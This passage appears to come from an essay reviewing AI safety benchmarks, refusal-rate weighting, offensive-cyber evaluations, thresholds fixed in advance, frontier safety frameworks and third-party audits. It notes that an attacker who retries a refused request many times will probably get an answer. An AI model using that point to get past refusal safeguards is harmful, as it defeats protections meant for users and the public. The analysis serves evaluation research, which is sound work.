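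Benchmarks rarely supply the inputs for this kind of calculation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. It also found that 81% covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests.

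Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, which looks like a small difference. But hateful requests are also nearly three times as common. The calculation gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate. (Two of the paper's other prevalence figures, for violence and sexual content, seem to have changed places.)

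This adjustment estimates how often harm might arise in ordinary use, but it doesn't measure severity, and it is a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker. If a model refuses 97.8% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer.

### When an indicator stops being useful

Anterola and colleagues use three tests from earlier work on risk modelling to choose an indicator. It should be unsaturated, independent researchers should have validated it, and it should measure something closely related to the risk. Cybench, a popular benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, fails the first test:

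| | Cybench | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaturated? | No, models solve about 93% | Yes, the best models average 22 of 32 steps |
| Validated? | Yes, several companies have used it | Partly, as no outside group has repeated the results |
| Relevant to the risk? | Partly, because it consists of separate puzzles | Highly, because it covers a whole attack |

The UK's AI Security Institute has used the simulated attack to test successive models. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, though it had a smaller computing budget than later models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22, with GPT-5.5 finishing 2 of its 10 runs and Mythos Preview 6 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, but the test clearly separates both from GPT-4o, whereas Cybench could no longer separate the leading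 models.

The comparison also shows that the three tests can conflict. Validation takes time because other groups have to obtain the benchmark, run it and publish their results, and models improve in the meantime. By the time enough people trust a benchmark, it may be too easy for the best models. Evaluators may then have to choose between that well-understood benchmark and a harder one with little evidence to support it.

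Like SWE-bench Verified, Cybench can still help rule out danger from weaker models. For leading models, a company needs a harder test, which someone has to fund.

### Protected and renewed questions

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a benchmark as equipment that wears out. In the paper's model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems. It becomes less useful as those systems improve, or as developers learn the answer or train for that kind of question.

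In standard test theory, if questions are otherwise alike, the information each one gives about a model's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. The product is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, but about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 13 of the easier questions to learn as much as from one of the harder ones.

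Replacing worn-out questions costs more as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. Esposito and Zhang argue that private producers will spend too little on this. Regulators, customers and rival companies all benefit from a good benchmark, but its producer receives only part of that benefit, so it stops spending when another dollar would still bring more than a dollar of benefit overall.

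Suppose that spending $I million on a benchmark creates benefits worth $20√I million. The next million adds about $10/√I million, which falls to $1 million at I = 100, so society would want the producer to spend $100 million. A producer that receives 30% of the benefit gains only about $3/√I million from the next million, so it stops at $9 million. That is less than a tenth of the best amount, although the producer receives nearly a third of the benefit. The figures are invented, and a different benefit curve would change the size of the gap, but a producer that receives only part of the benefit would always spend too little.

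Esposito and Zhang recommend public or quasi-public funding for benchmarks, with questions kept secret while they are in use. They would still publish the procedures, including who wrote the questions, how the producers check for leaks and whether the benchmark is close to saturation, so that secrecy doesn't hide bad work. The organisation in charge should be independent of the companies it tests, because a company with influence over a benchmark could favour its own strengths by choosing which abilities to include.

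The paper has less evidence than theory. It assumes that publishing questions makes a benchmark less valid and that publishing procedures makes it more valid, then derives the consequences. Its data come from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI work, and cover more than 1,000 professionals. Those doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that expert judgement is scarce, but it doesn't show how much society loses from poor benchmarks.

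Secrecy also protects against only some faults. Developers can still train on similar tasks, and a secret benchmark can still saturate, as Akhtar and colleagues noted. New questions help with both problems but can make new scores hard to compare with old ones, so the same models need to take both versions at each renewal, as METR arranged for its new tasks. Running both versions adds to the cost, as does using an audit test like NAEP to check whether gains on the main test are real.

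### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

A company that chooses its threshold after seeing a score can choose one that allows a release. Anterola and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fix the conditions for the simulated network attack before testing a model. These include the number of runs, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens. Performance rose by up to 59% when models had 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off, so without a fixed budget a company could get a reassuring result by stopping the test early.

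One rule requires stronger safeguards if the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero. With the method specified for calculating the interval, a single success puts the lower end above zero, however many runs there are. The rule therefore requires stronger safeguards after any success. This is defensible for a warning sign, but it lets one lucky run decide the matter, which the rule was intended to prevent.

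The opposite mistake, missing a real capability, is more worrying. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing all ten runs. The evaluators would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A rule fixed in advance can be consistently wrong, so someone should check its error rates before adopting it.

Companies also need a rule for what to do when a test saturates. Anthropic's research tasks could no longer show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, so the company relied on staff judgement. A stricter policy could treat a model that passes every such test as having the ability until a harder test shows otherwise. This would give developers a reason to build the next test early, but would also cause false alarms, possibly expensive ones, whenever a harder test wasn't ready in time.

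Companies need some freedom to revise their rules. Anthropic had a reasonable scientific case for lowering its warning line from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. To avoid choosing its own result, a company could publish each change with the reasons for it, and apply the change only to models it hasn't yet tested.

Existing policies contain few firm rules of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that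 had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also proposed the criteria, and other experts might weight them differently. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since it was scored. But a company that combined the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards.

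California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the framework the developer wrote, but not for missing a common standard, because none exists. The law can therefore favor vague commitments, since a company that promises little is less likely to be fined than one that makes precise commitments.

### Whether outsiders can check a judgement

Most of these safeguards rely more on judgement than a simple cut-off does. One objection is that judgement is harder to check. Alito argued in *Hall* that there was no agreement about which facts matter most in assessing how someone copes with daily life, so courts might treat similar prisoners differently. Florida's rule at least treated everyone with the same scores alike.

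Applying a rule consistently is valuable, but it doesn't make the rule right. Anyone could confirm that Hall's score was above 70, but that didn't establish whether he had a disability. Similarly, outsiders can easily verify that a model has passed a saturated benchmark without learning whether the model is dangerous. Removing judgement from the final decision also still leaves a lot of judgement in the choice of test and threshold, where people are less likely to notice it.

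The objection is stronger against AI companies than against courts. Courts hear experts from both sides and publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn their decisions. When a company decides that its own model is safe enough, there may be no opposing side, and much of the evidence is confidential. Stelling and colleagues found that 7 of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Even a crude numerical trigger is therefore worth keeping, provided that crossing it starts a fuller review in which the company must explain its decision and can draw on better evidence than the score.

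Outside review could supply some of what courts have. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts see confidential information and publish their conclusions. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon, which would mean giving auditors more access and relying less on companies' own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

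They also recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions fail. An audit might conclude, for example, that a model can't complete a network attack within a certain computing budget. If the developer later gave the model better tools, that finding would lapse. This addresses drift because developers couldn't use an old result to justify new decisions. However, companies would have to pay for repeated reviews, and there are still few qualified auditors.

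Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. To address the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor, the proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. It also recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urges research into other ways to pay for audits.
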